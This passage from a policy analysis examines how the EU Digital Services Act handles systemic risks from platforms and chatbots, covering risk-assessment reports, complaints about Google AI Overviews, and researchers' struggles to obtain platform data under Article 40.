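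The legal scholar Rachel Griffin questions the arrangement more fundamentally in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (2025), which describes the values companies must protect under the DSA as vaguely defined and contestable. People who disagree about what healthy civic discourse is will also disagree about what threatens it, and the DSA lets the company judge first. In *Why is enforcement of the DSA systemic risk framework still ignoring environmental risks?*, Griffin argues that companies' duties under the DSA clearly cover environmental harm from platforms and generative AI, and that enforcement omits this harm more because of political priorities than legal limits.

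This is a problem for the dual-track approach. Researchers could study environmental harm in the research track, and outsiders could point out that a company had ignored it. But the Commission would still choose which omissions to pursue, and that choice would be no less political with better evidence.

### Company priorities and "normal use"

Marsh has also argued that companies' own priorities are a source of risk. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services invited AlgorithmWatch to contribute to the Board's first report on systemic risks. In the response, *Risks come not just from technology*, Marsh (2025) wrote that his impression from recent meetings with some large services was that they were increasingly unwilling to go beyond what they saw as basic compliance, or even to comply at all. He saw no easy remedy, because more detailed guidance from the Commission could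 help but might also give companies a "bare minimum" to aim for.

In the submission, Marsh also criticised opaque enforcement. He praised Commission officials for seeking out new research, but outsiders learned how the Commission used it mainly from press releases, occasional large meetings and irregular personal contact. Researchers might therefore concentrate on visible subjects, such as social media during elections, and miss gaps that the Commission did not know it had. He suggested focused discussions with transparently chosen participants, and confidential ones for researchers who had passed vetting.

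Marsh urged the EU to consider chatbot risks from "normal use" as well as from deliberate abuse, such as a propagandist using a chatbot to write fake news. In normal use, a voter might ask for the election date and get the wrong one. A ban on propaganda prompts would not help that voter, who needs the company to correct the answer or send people to a reliable source.

This concern fits with Marsh's scepticism about AI and elections. In a 2024 explainer he called the hype on the subject somewhat overblown, and a later article turned to officials' use of chatbots. Someone can doubt that fakes will swing many votes and still worry about chatbots' ordinary mistakes. These could do harm without any manipulator, because millions of people consult chatbots and trust their answers.

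### Chatbots inside and outside search engines

Whether the DSA covers such mistakes depends partly on whether the chatbot is built into another service. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large AI models could come under the law if a company built them into a service the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. Google Search's duties therefore cover its AI-written summaries, and X's duties cover Grok, which is built into X.

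A standalone chatbot has no duty to assess systemic risks unless the Commission has designated it, even if it gives a voter the same wrong date as a designated service. Pinsent Masons reports in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated. It is unsettled whether the designation covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They argue that even on a narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

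Designating a service under the DSA may not be enough for regulators to judge its safeguards. In *Closing the accountability gap for AI Search*, Çetin and Stanusch argue that regulators also need the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act, and propose that companies submit it with their DSA assessments.

AlgorithmWatch's dispute with Google shows how hard it is to judge even a chatbot function that the DSA plainly covers. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch joined media associations and other groups in a complaint to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. According to Press Gazette's *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*, the groups wanted the Commission to open proceedings because the summaries cost publishers advertising revenue by keeping readers from clicking through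 to their sites. This systemic risk is unusual because journalism could lose its income even if every summary were accurate.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, Google had said it would not show AI summaries for news or politics. But in September the organisation easily obtained several that wrongly named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he had left office. Political summaries later became rarer, though AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to the complaint.

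In an October 2025 press release from AlgorithmWatch, Marsh said that Google claimed to have assessed the risks, "but the details are mysterious". MLex reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that Google had submitted an assessment before the European launch. Google had apparently met the formal requirement, but outsiders could not check whether it had examined the threat to publishers. AlgorithmWatch's own case also had a gap, because it stated that traffic to news sites was already drying up but was still asking Google for the figures that would show how far the summaries were responsible.

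### Did the first risk assessment reports help?

The published reports should have let outsiders make such checks. In July 2024, before any had appeared, Marsh noted that many people expected the early reports to be poor and to improve with time. He doubted they would improve quickly, because companies would write their second assessments in 2024 without outside comment on the first, and the public would not see the second set until late 2025.

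The timetable proved him largely right. On 2 December 2025, about a year after the first reports appeared, Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, still expected the second set "in the coming weeks". Public criticism of the first reports could therefore not have influenced any assessments before those of 2025, two years after the first.

Reviewers also found the first round of risk assessments poor. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* concludes that they fell far short of their potential, because companies paid too little attention to how design creates risk and were vague about their data, metrics and methods. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues likewise found that companies tended to focus on symptoms, such as the amount of illegal content, and neglected causes. A company that counts only illegal posts would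 miss a false election date or a loss of traffic to newspapers, since neither involves illegal content.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed all three rounds of risk assessments from 2023 to 2025 and identified five major gaps. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, the Center concluded that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. This is the strongest evidence of slow learning, because the review includes a round that companies prepared after outsiders had read and criticised the first reports.

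Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, was more favourable, welcoming a first glimpse of how companies understood the harms they must manage. Scott describes how regulators spent the following year searching the reports for the most prominent and recurrent risks. But Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, considers the Board's resulting report largely a descriptive compilation that fails to deliver the law's intended risk-based approach.

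These judgements are not entirely independent of Marsh's work. In 2024 he thanked Watolla, Broughton Micova, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a member of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The later agreement with his prediction comes partly from a group that had already discussed the problem together.

AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!*, an unsigned article from October 2025, calls the first reports out of date and says they brought no real benefit overall. But it credits the DSA with some success elsewhere, such as TikTok's decision that a rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app was too risky for the EU. Marsh's comments that month were narrower. He criticised the secrecy around AI Overviews, and said in the AlgorithmWatch press release that companies had continually asked outsiders to trust that they had good data on their risks. He added that under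 the new access rules, "now we may actually see that data ourselves".

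## What data do outside researchers need, and can they get it?

A researcher who sends a chatbot 1,000 election questions can work out how often it answers them wrongly, but not how many voters it misled, because the researcher chose the questions and how often to ask them. Estimating the number of misled voters would also require knowing how many people asked such questions and how many of them got an answer. Only the company has those figures. AlgorithmWatch obtained a few of them from Microsoft in 2024.

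### What Microsoft's data showed

AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft for the data as part of its Copilot tests before the three German state elections. Researchers could not yet use Article 40(4), so it made the request under the Commission's election guidelines instead. AlgorithmWatch found clear spikes in queries that were probably about the elections, with a few thousand such queries in the four days around each vote. It could not tell whether people were deciding how to vote or looking up the results.

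The difference matters for judging the risk. Suppose Copilot received 3,000 such queries around the Brandenburg election, blocked 80% of them and made a clear error in 10% of its answers, in line with AlgorithmWatch's tests. If everyone asked before the polls closed, about 60 answers could have misled someone who hadn't voted yet. If 2,500 of the queries were about the results, only about 10 could have. Either figure is small for a whole state, but voters' real questions may have differed from the test prompts, and Copilot was only one of several chatbots.

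A second request could have narrowed this down. Microsoft might have split the count at 6 p.m. on election day, when German polls close, or sorted the queries by whether they concerned candidates, voting procedure or results. It might also have reported how many its safeguard had blocked. Even then, AlgorithmWatch would have needed a survey to find out whether an answer changed anyone's vote.

AlgorithmWatch had mostly "one shot" at choosing the data, with little opportunity to ask again after seeing the first batch. Researchers normally refine their questions as they learn what a dataset contains. AlgorithmWatch said the process was uncertain and challenging for Microsoft too, so Microsoft's unwillingness may not have been the main obstacle.

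### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers only public data, such as posts and their engagement counts, so researchers could not have used it to get these figures. They apply directly to the company and must meet several of the same conditions as vetted researchers. AlgorithmWatch's *Accessing Public Data from Online Platforms & Search Engines* (2025), a guide for non-profit organisations, says that applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but that they may wait some weeks and have to answer follow-up questions.

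Article 40(4) is the route to non-public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives examples such as moderation records and exposure logs, which list what a service has shown its users. Comparable logs for a chatbot could show what people asked and what it replied.

### From application to delivery

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure for requesting data. A team that wanted Copilot's usage data today would start with Microsoft's data catalogue, a public list of the kinds of data the company holds. The catalogue should list data on the risks the company has identified, but it need not be exhaustive, and researchers can ask for data it omits.

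The team would then apply through an EU website, either to the Irish coordinator or to its own national one. The national coordinator would add an initial assessment and forward the application to the Irish one. Within 80 working days, the Irish coordinator must either send Microsoft a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.

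The reasoned request also specifies how the researchers will get access. Microsoft might send them the data or let them analyse it in a secure processing environment, a protected system from which they cannot copy it.

Microsoft could then ask for changes. If it claimed not to have the data, the coordinator would check whether, for example, encryption made the data inaccessible. Trade secrets are not an automatic reason to refuse, but they can justify stricter conditions, so Microsoft might ask that researchers see query logs only in a secure environment. It could also propose mediation, but the coordinator could decline to take part and would still make the final decision.

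Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the maximum duration of the data access process at 175 working days, or close to nine months. That allows 80 days for the application, 30 for a request for changes and 65 for mediation. A team that needed data before a September election might have to apply the previous December.

### AlgorithmWatch's proposals and the final rules

These details come from a delegated act, a set of supplementary rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025. AlgorithmWatch had called the October 2024 draft a strong starting point and proposed changes in three areas, based partly on its experience with Microsoft. Its response also included other researchers' suggestions for the draft's list of data types.

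One group of proposals borrowed good practice from outside the DSA to make companies report data accurately. Marsh had already noted cases where platform figures had been shown to be inaccurate. Under the final rules, companies should supply documentation with the data, including logs of changes and codebooks that explain each variable. This helps researchers notice inconsistencies, but it is not an independent check of the figures.

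AlgorithmWatch also wanted the rules to accommodate a wide range of researchers and methods, and the final rules partly do. Companies may not restrict the software that researchers use, and may not impose their own rules on storing or deleting data unless the coordinator has included them in the request. DSA Observatory's *Three key points on the Delegated Act* had asked that research organisations be allowed to run their own secure environments, to make them less dependent on the platforms. The final rules allow a third party to operate one. But the DSA itself still requires researchers to belong to a research organisation.

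In its remaining proposals, AlgorithmWatch wanted regulators to draw on expert advice and use their powers fairly to help researchers. Under the final rules, coordinators may consult independent experts and must publish an overview of every reasoned request. Once some requests succeed, later applicants can learn from these overviews.

The catalogues partly address the researchers' concern about types of data. But they focus on risks the company has already recognised, and outsiders may most need data on a risk it has overlooked. The rules also only partly solve the "one shot" problem. A team that discovered it needed hourly figures could face another long wait if the coordinator treated the request as a new application.

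In *New Data Access rules are here*, Marsh called the text of the rules "quite promising" but said only practical use would show whether it worked. Many platforms had complied poorly with other parts of the DSA, and he thought regulators would need to be firm with them.

### Marsh's practical objections

In his 2024 report on systemic risks, Marsh found that researchers raised practical problems more often than the definition of "systemic risk". For example, they had to guess what data a company might hold before they could ask for it. They must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate, which is hard for a dataset they have never seen. *Seeing in the dark* makes a similar argument about "unknown unknowns" and concludes that researchers often cannot predict exactly what data they will need. The data catalogues should reduce the guesswork, but Katrin Weller of the German social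 science institute GESIS said in a September 2026 keynote that they were superficial so far, according to the summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

Researchers also can't predict when they will get data, yet they must tell funders when a project will start and what it will deliver. AlgorithmWatch filed a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections on 17 February 2024, the day the right to request data was due to take effect. The rules needed to use that right came 20 months later, long after the vote. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a circular problem, in which grants require access to data but pursuing access requires funding. This especially disadvantages early-career researchers and poorer institutions.

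Marsh also argued that broad research into how platforms work should qualify, even if it didn't address a specific risk or extended beyond the EU. For example, a researcher can't tell whether election week is unusual without knowing how many people normally ask a chatbot about politics.

The Commission later accepted much of this argument for public data in its December 2025 decision to fine X. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X had wanted research to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU, but the Commission rejected that reading. Researchers may collect posts about elections worldwide if the comparison helps explain risks to EU elections. It remains unclear how far they may use the results for other purposes, since the law requires them to use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding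 systemic risks in the EU.

CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* warns that if researchers interpret systemic risk broadly to obtain more data, authorities may later apply the same interpretation when they enforce the law against platforms. Marsh and Loi's dual-track approach is meant to prevent this, but the access rules do not require the Commission to keep the interpretation used for data access separate from the one used for enforcement.

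### Is scraping legal?

Researchers who can't get data from a company can sometimes collect it themselves by scraping (using software to copy what appears on a website). Platforms' terms of service often prohibit this. Marsh reported in 2024 that researchers worried about breaking those terms. Facebook had threatened AlgorithmWatch over scraping in 2021, and X has sued researchers.

The Commission's decision against X gives researchers who scrape public data some protection. It found that a contractual ban on independent access to public data contradicts Article 40(12), and told X to stop imposing such a ban on researchers who meet the article's conditions. Marsh and Seiling add that these researchers don't need to ask permission first, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the article forbids. But X may still detect and block a scraper, and the researchers would then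 have to prove that they qualify. They must also comply with data protection law.

The benefit is less certain for chatbot research, because the case concerned posts already on a social network, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each question. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots in designated services, researchers could test more of them through their public websites and depend less on APIs.

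### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Companies have reasons to be cautious about sharing data. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and families, and logs of those conversations could identify them even without names. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, objected in its *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024) that the draft lacked sufficient safeguards and did not say who would be liable if researchers misused data or suffered a breach. Civil society groups had privacy concerns too. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation, wanted the rules to prevent law enforcement bodies from becoming vetted researchers.

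The main reply is that protection can vary with the data. Microsoft's figures on election queries were basic usage data, which are far less sensitive than full conversations. The coordinator can require a secure environment for conversations, and the DSA also lets it end access for researchers who no longer meet the conditions. Weller also pointed out that platforms which call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell such data to customers. That weakens the companies' argument about data they already sell, but not about private conversations.

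Too much protection can also make data useless. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that companies narrow the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Microsoft's totals, for example, revealed little about individuals, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell from them why people had asked.

### Have researchers received the data?

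According to Weller, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data as of mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after applications opened. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for social media data. Coordinators were still assessing them.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an early rejection in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied on 28 October 2025 for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The Irish coordinator refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of seven criteria. For instance, the team had not adequately proved its independence or data security, or justified the data and time periods it requested. It also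 could not establish that its members worked at universities, because the supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal procedure that needed lawyers and security specialists from the start. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. They accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. But both authors already knew the field well, and two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot on data access, so smaller organisations may find the standard very hard to meet.

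AlgorithmWatch applied through the German coordinator in the same week. It asked how many people still visited other websites after a Google search and how many stayed to read the AI Overview. If Weller's account is right, AlgorithmWatch had no approval by mid-September either.

Researchers have also had difficulty getting public data. On 3 October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and other researchers asked large platforms for the most-viewed public posts in each EU country. Marsh said in an AlgorithmWatch press release that the aim was to quickly identify which content could have the greatest impact. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X*, all five companies declined, though TikTok first considered the request.

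The Commission has acted on some failures to share public data. In June 2025 it made commitments by AliExpress binding, and in October it issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. It also fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access. X had no defined process for assessing applications during the first five months, and later assigned three part-time employees to the work. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It steered rejected applicants towards paid access, although equivalent data cost at least $5,000 a month. The Commission ordered X to provide free access and to submit a plan by mid-April 2026.
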